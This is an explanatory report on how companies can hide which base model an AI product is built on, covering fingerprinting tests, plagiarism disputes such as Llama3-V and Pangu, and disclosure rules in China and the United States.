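Some researchers keep their own records of base models, so they don't depend on uploaders filling in the right field. The European Open Source AI Index, maintained by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, assesses how open a model's weights, training data, code and documentation are. It assesses the base model and the finished model separately, which matters because a company may publish everything about its fine-tuning while leaving the base model undocumented. The index focuses on models whose makers present them as open, so it isn't a register of commercial AI products.

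*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani et al., 2023) also covers products. It records links between datasets, models and applications, such as Microsoft Bing's reliance on GPT-4, so it can include wrappers, which Hugging Face's base model field can't. But the first version covered only 128 models, and someone has to find and enter each link, which is difficult when a company keeps its supplier secret.

More recent projects examine a small number of models in more detail. *Model Maps* (2026) manually charts the dependencies of 15 model families from 13 organisations, using public technical reports. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) automates much of this work with a system called ModSleuth. It uses an AI agent to read technical reports, model cards and code, and repeats the search for each earlier model or dataset it finds. Every link must have supporting evidence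 in an official source. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps.

Most of these dependencies would not fit in a base_model field. The Allen Institute for AI used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to generate some training examples for its open model Olmo 3 and to judge answers during reinforcement learning. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on a mathematics dataset filtered with a classifier that was itself trained using Llama. Neither use required the finished model to contain Qwen's or Llama's weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues argue that model cards are too flat to record how one model helped to make the data that trained another. In several cases, the developers themselves had not known about the links the researchers found.

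This suggests that some companies can't give a complete account of their model's origins. They have less excuse for leaving out the base model itself, since they had to load its weights to train it further.

ModSleuth and the hand-drawn maps both depend on what developers publish. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their results a lower bound and warn against using them to compare companies, since a model can appear to have few dependencies only because its maker disclosed little.

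## Can outsiders identify a base model that was not disclosed?

Outsiders can often identify an undisclosed base model. If they have the weights of both the product's model and the suspected base model, they can usually show that the two share an origin, even after heavy further training. If a company offers its model only through an API, they can compare its answers with those of possible base models, but the results are less certain. Without access to the weights or an API, they mostly depend on leaks and accidents.

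Licences, the EU's public summary and Hugging Face's base_model field all rely on a company to name its base model truthfully. If Larkspur calls Lark its own model, Northlight can't enforce its licence unless it can show that Lark came from Boreal.

Researchers call the task of identifying an undisclosed base model model provenance testing or LLM fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as an identifiable signature that distinguishes one model from others. A fingerprint usually comes from characteristics the model already has, unlike a watermark, which a developer adds deliberately.

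### With the weights

The quickest check is to open the files that come with the weights. The configuration file gives the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers, and another file contains the tokenizer. If both match Boreal's, Lark is worth investigating further. But many developers reuse published architectures and tokenizers for models they train from scratch, so the weights are much better evidence.

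*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the random values given to a model's weights before training. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to different patterns in the input. The role each unit ends up with depends on those starting values. If Northlight trained Boreal twice from different random values, unit 17 in one version would correspond to unit 17 in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't change their order.

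To compare Lark with Boreal, a tester would:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure the cosine similarity between the weights of every unit in Lark and every unit in Boreal.
2. Pair each Lark unit with a Boreal unit so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired units have the same positions, using a rank correlation. The result is 1 if every unit is paired with its counterpart and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
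4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability of so strong a result if the models had started from independent random numbers.
5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

An extremely small combined p-value indicates that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The test correctly flagged all 69 related pairs. For related pairs that included Llama 2, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent.

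One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 percent of the number used in its original training. That is slightly above the one-third share at which the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider. A base model can therefore still be clearly identifiable after a modification that heavy. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

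Larkspur could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, which changes their positions but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. Each unit combines two signals, and anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both signals in the same way. The tester pairs the units by one signal, pairs them again by the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version still detected the connection after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also find partial copying, and the researchers used it to work out which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

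Neither version shows which of two related models came first, and the weight distances used in the Model Atlas don't either. Both versions also classify a student model as independent of its teacher if it was distilled into newly initialized weights.

Other weight comparisons are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two parameter-based fingerprints showed clearly lower similarity between Llama 2 and some of its heavily fine-tuned versions. The paper's own method, TrFP, gave similarities close to 1 for all of them.

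Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal responses to requests they should refuse. Its method matched all 76 derivatives tested, including merges, to the correct one of six model families, but the margins were narrowest for merges. Every derivative belonged to one of those families, so the task was easier than deciding whether a model has an undisclosed parent at all. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses multiple parents by returning a set of related models, and its method limits the chance of a false attribution.

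### With an API only

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, considered a startup that fine-tunes another company's model, claims to have trained its own from scratch and sells access through an API. Their test compares the models' answers:

1. Choose about 3,000 short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
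2. Send the prompts to Lark, to Boreal and to several control models that are known not to be Lark's ancestors. Record only the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often Lark gives the same token as Boreal, and how often it gives the same token as each control.
4. Test whether Lark agrees with Boreal significantly more often than with every control. A statistical correction keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from random sampling at or below 5 percent.

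No fixed level of agreement counts as a match. Suppose Lark agrees with Boreal on 45 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 43 percent. That gap could be chance with 3,000 prompts, but with 10,000 it would be statistically significant, and the test would return a match.

Nikolić and colleagues found that with more prompts, the test caught more true derivatives but also produced more false matches, because it began to detect models that were slightly alike for other reasons. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the matches were correct (the precision), and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true derivatives (the recall). When the tester started with one suspected parent, precision was close to 100 percent. That result is more relevant to a dispute in which Northlight already suspects Larkspur.

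Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55 percent in one set of models and below 10 percent in a more varied set. Two medical models may agree simply because both specialize in medicine, so the controls should include other medical models.

These experiments covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, but none had more than 4 billion parameters, and commercial models are often far larger. The researchers also assumed that nobody had tried to evade the test. A company that knew about the test could add noise to its answers, and a product's hidden instructions could also change the first token.

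*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents LLMPrint, which replaces random prompts with ones designed to make a base model and its derivatives choose the same token from a pair. Across five base models and about 700 suspect models, it had a high detection rate and almost no false positives. But it needs detailed responses or many repeated queries, and companies can restrict both.

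### Traces of the training order

A model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether a model came from a particular training run.

Suppose Northlight shuffled Boreal's training text and kept a record of the order. It can measure how probable Lark finds each passage and subtract the same measurement for an unrelated reference model, since some passages are easier to predict than others. It then calculates

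φ = ρ(log p_Lark(xᵢ) − log p_ref(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its place in the training order and ρ is the rank correlation. If Larkspur trained Lark independently, the correlation should be close to zero, even if it used exactly the same text, because Lark would have no connection with Northlight's random order. A significant positive correlation counts as a match.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the models with weak results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid their base had also damaged them. The test still worked on an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but it needed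 256 million tokens of queries.

The test can work even if the API returns only words and not their probabilities. But Northlight would have to run it or share its training data in the order the model saw it, which many developers won't do for copyright or competitive reasons. The researchers suggest releasing the order for a small part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result. A journalist or customer could not run this test on most commercial models today.

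| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | Found all 69 related pairs |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | Access to both models' internal activity | 76 derivatives | Right family every time |
| Nikolić and colleagues | API and control models | Over 600, up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
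| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | API with detailed responses or many queries | About 700 suspects | Almost no false positives |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | API and the base's training order | Over 40 fine-tunes, up to 12 billion parameters | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six |

Developers can make detection easier by planting a signal in a model before release, such as a fixed reply to a secret phrase. This doesn't help identify models already released without one, and merging a model with another can dilute the signal. *FPEdit* (2025) tested this by merging a Llama 2 model that had a signal with a related model that had none, in different proportions. The signal from one older method survived at every ratio, while FPEdit's own method was designed to balance durability against the model's quality and the signal's secrecy.

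Distillation remains a difficult case for all these methods. Comparing answers can link a student model to its teacher model, as it did for DeepSeek's distilled models, but it can't show whether Larkspur fine-tuned Boreal's weights or trained another model on Boreal's answers.

### With neither weights nor an API

An outsider may have only text that someone else generated, such as posts on social media. Kuditipudi and colleagues searched such text for phrases from different stages of the base model's training. They needed several hundred thousand tokens, even when the text came from the unmodified base model. Another version of the test worked with a few hundred tokens but involved retraining part of the model several times.

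In practice, accidental leaks are more useful than statistical methods. The identifier in Composer 2's traffic included the name Kimi K2.5. But a company can block this kind of inspection or rename the model, so finding nothing doesn't rule out an undisclosed base model.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Two Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text, on 29 May 2024. According to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024), a GitHub user reported on 2 June that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University.

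The code was also very similar, with some variables renamed, and the tokenizer included special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had invented. In a discussion on MiniCPM's Hugging Face page, the user pzc163 added that Llama3-V's author had misdescribed part of the architecture, apparently without understanding the code.

This evidence suggested copying, but someone could have reused the code and tokenizer without the weights. ModelBest had stronger evidence. Its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling ancient characters on bamboo slips and had never published the data. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V could also read these characters and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. A separately trained model would be very unlikely to do both.

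Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes their admission that "our architecture is very similar". Zhu and Zhao (2024) reported in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* that they apologised for not checking the work's originality. Sharma said that Aljadery had written the code and hadn't answered their request for the training code, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*. The two students didn't explicitly admit to copying weights in their apology, but the shared mistakes are close to conclusive evidence of it, and they offered no other explanation.

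The name Llama3-V credited Meta's model but not MiniCPM, the more immediate source.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that the model showed an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling, which means copying parts of a smaller model to make a larger one with several specialised sections, then training it further.

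HonestAGI compared the spread of the attention weights in each layer of two models and found a correlation of 0.927, according to zhangxinyue (2025). This would suggest that one model was derived from the other, under the ranges the modelDNA paper cites. But the method reduces millions of weights in each layer to a few summary figures, so two models can have similar curves across their layers without having similar individual weights. Only a comparison with many unrelated pairs of models would show how unusual 0.927 is.

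The accuser also found a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code but weak evidence that it reused the weights, because open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 require developers to keep such notices when they reuse code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, which doesn't necessarily mean it was retracted. The Decoder found an archived copy.

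The claim is still contested. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could compare individual units instead of summary figures, but there appears to be no independent finding that both sides accept.

### Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a Korean government contest for models trained from scratch. Ko called it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project, The Asia Business Daily reported.

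The main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between the models' LayerNorm weights, according to KoreaTechDesk. LayerNorm weights are scale factors that strengthen or weaken signals inside a model. They usually start at 1 and remain positive, so almost any two sets have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1.0, 0.8, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.2, 0.7) have a cosine similarity of 0.93, even though the second set is highest where the first is lowest. Subtracting each set's average before comparing them gives the Pearson correlation, which is −0.94 in this example.

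Upstage held a public verification session the next day and disclosed the model's full training record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage also responded to a separate claim that it had copied source code and altered the licence. According to Digital Today, the company said it had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase under Apache 2.0 to make the model easier for developers to run, and had since corrected the licence wording.

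Sionic AI then repeated its analysis with two kinds of comparison that the original claim had needed, a known derivative and an unrelated model. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives these results:

| Models | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and base | 1.00 | 1.00 |
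| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open had a lower cosine similarity to GLM than Microsoft's unrelated model did. Sionic AI revised its conclusion and accepted that LayerNorm weights alone, which made up about 190,000 of Solar Open's roughly 100 billion parameters, can't establish whether one model came from another. Sionic AI thereby withdrew its evidence against Upstage, but this didn't independently prove that Solar Open was original. Upstage's training records were more direct evidence of originality, and only Upstage could supply them.

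### Similarity without copying

Shared training data is a common cause of false positives in comparisons of models' answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a base model and its derivative. Zhu and colleagues also found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of Amber, an independently trained model, than to those of Code Llama, a fine-tune of Llama 2.

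Zhu and colleagues checked whether shared data would also cause false positives in their weight tests. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. Of 16 p-values from four tests at different stages of training, one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. The original LLaMA and Llama 2, which share a developer and much of their design, also tested as independent. A shared architecture or dataset is therefore much less of a problem for a well-designed weight test than for a comparison of answers.

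The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many independent models are tested. Suppose a journalist tests 1,000 products for signs of Boreal, and only 20 are built on it. A test that finds 85 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 2 percent of independent models would catch 17 of the 20, but it would also flag about 20 independent products, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. A positive result would be far more reliable for a single product that had Boreal's unusual tokenizer or had leaked Boreal's name, because the journalist would have had good reason to suspect it before running the test.

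## Do other laws require a product to name its base model?

China requires many AI apps offered to the public to name the model they run on. The United States has no general rule like this. Its laws mostly prohibit misleading statements, so a company takes a legal risk if it calls someone else's model its own, but usually not if it says nothing about the model.

### China's display rule

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), regularly publishes notices listing the generative AI services it has cleared for public use. The notices also include an instruction that products already online display the model's name and official number in a prominent place or on the product details page. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) describes the notice of 17 March 2026 this way. According to the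 financial news service 智通財經 (2025), a Beijing notice of 31 December 2025 included almost the same instruction for apps and specified that the name is that of the cleared AI service the app uses.

A company gets its number in one of two ways. If it offers its own model to the public, it files the service for the CAC to review. If its app directly calls a model that another company has already filed, through an API or otherwise, it registers the app with the local cyberspace office, which is simpler.

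The display rule therefore covers wrappers, which the EU's public summary doesn't cover. If Northlight has filed Boreal in China and Larkspur sells Lark there as a wrapper around it, Larkspur has to register Lark and tell users that Lark runs on Boreal. Like the EU duty, the rule has no revenue threshold, and Northlight can't waive it.

Between the end of February and the end of October 2026, the number of registered apps nearly doubled from 481 to 955, and the number of filed services rose from 796 to 1,245. The later totals come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which says they don't equal the number of models or companies.

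### Which apps it covers

The filing system is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). Article 2 limits the measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, so an assistant available only to Larkspur's staff is exempt. Filing and registration apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a broad and vague category.

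It is less certain whether a product sold only to businesses serves "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, describes two views. The first is that the Measures don't cover a tool that a few specific business customers use internally. The second is that they may cover a company that sells a standard AI service to any business, particularly if those customers build it into products for their own users. Lark is an office assistant on general sale, so its provider would be safer assuming that the rule applies.

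The rule is much weaker once a company has its own model. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a legal guide to the two procedures, says that writing prompts or connecting a filed model to a company's documents usually leaves the app in the registration category. But if a company fine-tunes or restructures the model so heavily that it controls an independent model service, it may have to file that service itself. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers may also have to file. China has no numerical threshold like the EU's one third of the original compute. Mondaq suggests considering whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially, who controls the model and who is responsible for its answers.

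If Larkspur fine-tunes Boreal and files the result as "Lark", it presumably has to display the name "Lark", and the notices don't seem to require it to mention Boreal. A filing normally explains the model's origin, so the regulator would probably still learn about Boreal, but users would not.

Foreign companies in China have used both routes. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant uses ByteDance's Skylark model, Volvo's uses ByteDance's Doubao, and BMW's uses a third-party Chinese model. Siemens completed a separate filing for a model called Xiaoyu in December 2025. On the natural reading of the rule, a Volvo driver should be able to find the name Doubao, while a Siemens customer would see only the name Xiaoyu, even if Xiaoyu was built on another model.

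### Where the name appears

A company can put the disclosure either in a prominent place or on the product details page. The details page, like the about page that Meta's license allows, makes it easy to comply without drawing attention. Alibaba keeps a separate notice about the algorithm and model filings for Quark (夸克), its search app and assistant, among the app's online terms, which someone chatting with Quark would have little reason to open.

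The official number can itself identify the model to an informed reader. IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (October 2026) reported that Apple had added three numbers to the Chinese regulatory records of its recent iPhones. One is for Apple Intelligence, and the other two are for models from Alibaba. The number ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 contains a province, the Chinese name of Alibaba's Qwen and what looks like a date. These numbers appear in records for the phones rather than in app notices.

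Local guidance can be less strict than the CAC's notices. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), says that companies "may" display the number prominently on their website or app. Its passage on display doesn't mention the model's name.

### Enforcement in China

The penalty for leaving out the name is unclear, partly because we don't know which legal text contains the duty. Digital Policy Alert attributes it to the Interim Measures, but the articles of the Measures don't appear to mention displaying a model's name. The instruction is in the CAC's notices. If the penalties in the Measures apply anyway, they are fairly mild for a first offence. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains that the final text dropped the fines proposed in the draft. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities prefer to order a correction first, and can suspend the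 service if the company refuses or the breach is serious.

Chinese authorities act against companies that skip filing or registration. A national campaign that began in April 2026 made this one of its first priorities. By Mondaq's account, the campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, for many kinds of offence. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that local penalties in 2025 mostly concerned harmful content and missing filings or registrations. There appears to be no public case of a company penalised only for failing to display a model's name, and no count of how many apps display one.

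Compliance is probably patchy. On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on its inspections of AI services. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, many companies still believed that if they only called a filed model through an API, the model's maker was responsible for compliance. A company that doesn't know it must register is unlikely to know that it must display the model's name.

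### Presto Automation and "our technology"

The closest US case concerns Presto Voice, a machine that Presto Automation sold to take orders at drive-through restaurants. From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit Presto deployed used speech recognition technology that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto didn't start developing its own until early 2022. In filings for investors, it nevertheless called Hi Auto's technology "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology".

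The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found these descriptions misleading in its order of 14 January 2025, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto had not written that it built the technology itself, but the SEC reasoned that phrases like "our technology" implied this and that Presto had left out the fact that would have corrected the impression. Presto had mentioned Hi Auto in one press release as a development partner, but the SEC considered this inadequate because it didn't explain that Hi Auto's technology powered the product.

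The order applies Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which prohibits anyone selling securities from obtaining money through an untrue statement of a material fact, or by omitting a material fact needed to keep other statements from being misleading. The SEC needs to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC cited an investment bank's August 2023 questions to Presto about whether the supplier provided the underlying AI and whether Presto could still serve its largest voice customer if the supplier ended the relationship. An investor in any company that builds its product on another company's model might ask the same questions.

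After learning of the investigation, Presto used its October 2023 annual report to explain Hi Auto's role. The SEC ordered Presto not to violate these rules again but imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and cooperation (Ropes & Gray, *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration*, 2025). A company with stronger finances might be fined.

The SEC's order is a limited precedent. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, which don't bind anyone else. The case also covered Presto's claim that its product eliminated human order-taking. When Presto deployed its own technology, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered most of the customers' orders. It is hard to know whether the SEC would have acted over Presto's disclosures about its supplier, Hi Auto, alone.

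In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can't sue under a similarly worded securities rule over a "pure omission", meaning silence that doesn't make any other statement misleading. If Larkspur tells investors only that it sells an office assistant, it probably hasn't misled them about the model.

Some smaller companies with publicly traded shares have a more direct duty. SEC rules require them to name their principal suppliers in their annual reports if this is material to understanding the business. The rule dates from a time when suppliers mostly sold physical goods, but a company whose only product runs on Boreal would struggle to argue that Northlight isn't a principal supplier.

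### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to mislead.

Calling a wrapper "our proprietary model" is risky because most buyers would think Larkspur owns the model, which it doesn't. The claim would probably be material, since companies make such claims to persuade people to buy. A small link to a notice that names Boreal might not help, because the FTC doesn't accept fine print that contradicts the main claim.

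Larkspur would have a better defence if it had fine-tuned Boreal under a licence that lets it own its changes, because "proprietary" would then be partly true. The FTC would have to show that customers took the phrase to mean that Larkspur had built the whole model, and that this mattered to them. It might matter a great deal to a bank that avoids models from certain countries, but not at all to someone who wants help with emails.

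Not naming the base model is usually safe here too. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker had failed to warn farmers adequately about a rare but dangerous fuel hazard. The FTC found that this wasn't deceptive, because saying nothing doesn't necessarily create a false belief, but that it was unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid. Failing to disclose a base model would rarely meet that test, although it might if Larkspur secretly sent confidential documents to Northlight's servers.

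The FTC appears never to have brought a case against a company for hiding its base model. The agency could order Larkspur to stop making the claim, but it generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under many state consumer laws.

Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Under *Dastar*, however, a false claim about who created a product may not be enough. In *Crocs v. Effervescent* (2024), a federal appeals court let a rival shoemaker pursue a claim over advertisements that called a shoe material "patented". The rival argued that the word misled buyers about the material's qualities, not just about who invented it. A competitor of Larkspur would need a similar argument, for example that "proprietary" led buyers to expect better privacy.

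### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, but it doesn't require them to name a base model. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that makes a system or service available to Californians has had to post a summary of the datasets on its website. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including who the datasets came from, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

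California's law counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use as a developer. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, expressly including changes from fine-tuning. This definition covers far more companies than the EU's compute threshold does. If Larkspur fine-tunes Boreal on a billion tokens of office correspondence and Lark becomes noticeably better at writing letters, Larkspur has to publish a summary in California but not in the EU.

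The California summary, however, covers the data the developer itself used for training. Larkspur can therefore describe its office correspondence in full without mentioning Boreal. A careful reader might wonder how Larkspur trained a fluent assistant on so little text, but the law doesn't require the company to explain.

Distillation could change the result. If Larkspur trained Lark on Boreal's answers, it would arguably have to identify Northlight as a source of the dataset. Larkspur could reply that it was the source itself, because it generated the data using Boreal. On synthetic data, the law requires a developer to disclose only whether it used any. A wrapper company that has trained nothing would have little or nothing to report.

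AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

### Selling to the US government

A government agency, like any large customer, can ask for the base model's name as a condition of the sale. In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain several items when they buy a large language model, including a model, system or data card, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report problems. A card would often name the base model, but the memorandum doesn't list the name as a separate item.

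The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. The clause would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract, and to use only American ones. A contractor might try to meet the disclosure requirement by writing "Lark", the name of the system it bought. But it couldn't reliably promise that Lark was American without finding out about Boreal.

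Such terms require disclosure to the agency, but not to the public and not always to the employees who use the product. Violating them can still have more serious consequences than violating any other US rule discussed here. A company that knowingly gives a false answer to get paid may be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and an employee who reports it can receive part of the money recovered.

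### One chatbot, with and without the claim

Suppose Larkspur sells Lark, a wrapper around Boreal, in both China and the United States. In one version of its advertising, Larkspur calls Lark "an AI assistant for your office" and doesn't mention a model. In the other, it adds that Lark runs on "our proprietary model".

| Rule | Who would learn Boreal's name | If Larkspur says nothing about the model | If it says "our proprietary model" |
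|---|---|---|---|
| China's display rule | Regulator and public | Breach | Breach, unless it also displays Boreal's name |
| US securities law | Investors, if the omission would mislead them | Usually no breach | Probably a breach if Larkspur says it to investors |
| FTC Act | Customers, if the omission would mislead them | Usually no breach | Probably a breach |
| California's AB 2013 | Nobody | No breach | No breach of this law |
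| Federal contract terms | The agency, if the contract asks | Breach only if the contract asks | Possible fraud if Larkspur says it to win the contract |

Only the Chinese rule reliably makes the first version unlawful. Under the US rules, Larkspur can keep Boreal secret from ordinary customers by choosing its words carefully, for example with "powered by advanced AI", which doesn't identify the model's maker. Calling it "our proprietary model" would be legally risky, so the US rules mainly discourage Larkspur from claiming the model as its own, rather than from hiding its origin.

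The Chinese rule has the opposite weakness. Larkspur could satisfy it by naming Boreal on the details page, even if the front page called Lark a breakthrough from Larkspur's own laboratory. Anyone who objected to that claim would have to rely on China's ordinary laws against false advertising.

A direct duty to name the base model is also easier to enforce. An inspector only has to check whether the name is on the page, while the FTC would have to show what customers understood and whether it mattered to them.

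### Trade secrets and confidential contracts

Companies have several reasons to object to naming a supplier. Rivals could copy a choice of model that took months of testing. Customers might go straight to Northlight and pay less. Larkspur's contract with Northlight may forbid it to reveal the relationship. Attackers could prepare by studying Boreal's known weaknesses. Naming the model is also a practical problem, since a product may send different requests to different models and change those models every few weeks.

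The trade secret argument is the weakest of these for a model that anyone can license. The name doesn't disclose Larkspur's prompts, its customers' data, its fine-tuning methods or the software around the model, which are most of what makes Lark different from other wrappers. In its October 2023 correction, Presto told investors who its supplier was and where it used the supplier's technology, and a competitor couldn't have built Presto Voice from that. A name is also hard to keep secret. The base model behind Cursor's Composer 2 became known within hours of the launch. US trade secret law doesn't protect information that someone works out by lawfully examining a product.

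xAI made a broader version of the argument against AB 2013. It sued California at the end of 2025, claiming that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets about its datasets, and a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 while the case continued. Even if xAI eventually wins, a list of datasets tells competitors much more about how to build a model than the name of a base model does.

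Larkspur could lose customers if they learned about Boreal, but that is a poor reason to keep the name secret. If customers would leave over the name, it affects their decision, which is the FTC's test for whether a fact is material.

The contract argument is stronger when disclosure is voluntary. Larkspur can't break its confidentiality agreement with Northlight just because a customer is curious. But such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so a legal duty would usually remove the conflict. Larkspur could also avoid the conflict by refusing the confidentiality term, although a small company may not have the bargaining power.

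The security concern is reasonable too, but it applies mostly to detailed version numbers and configurations. Larkspur could give those details to business customers in confidence and publish only the model's name. For a product that uses several models, a dated list on the details page would be more practical than a label on every answer.
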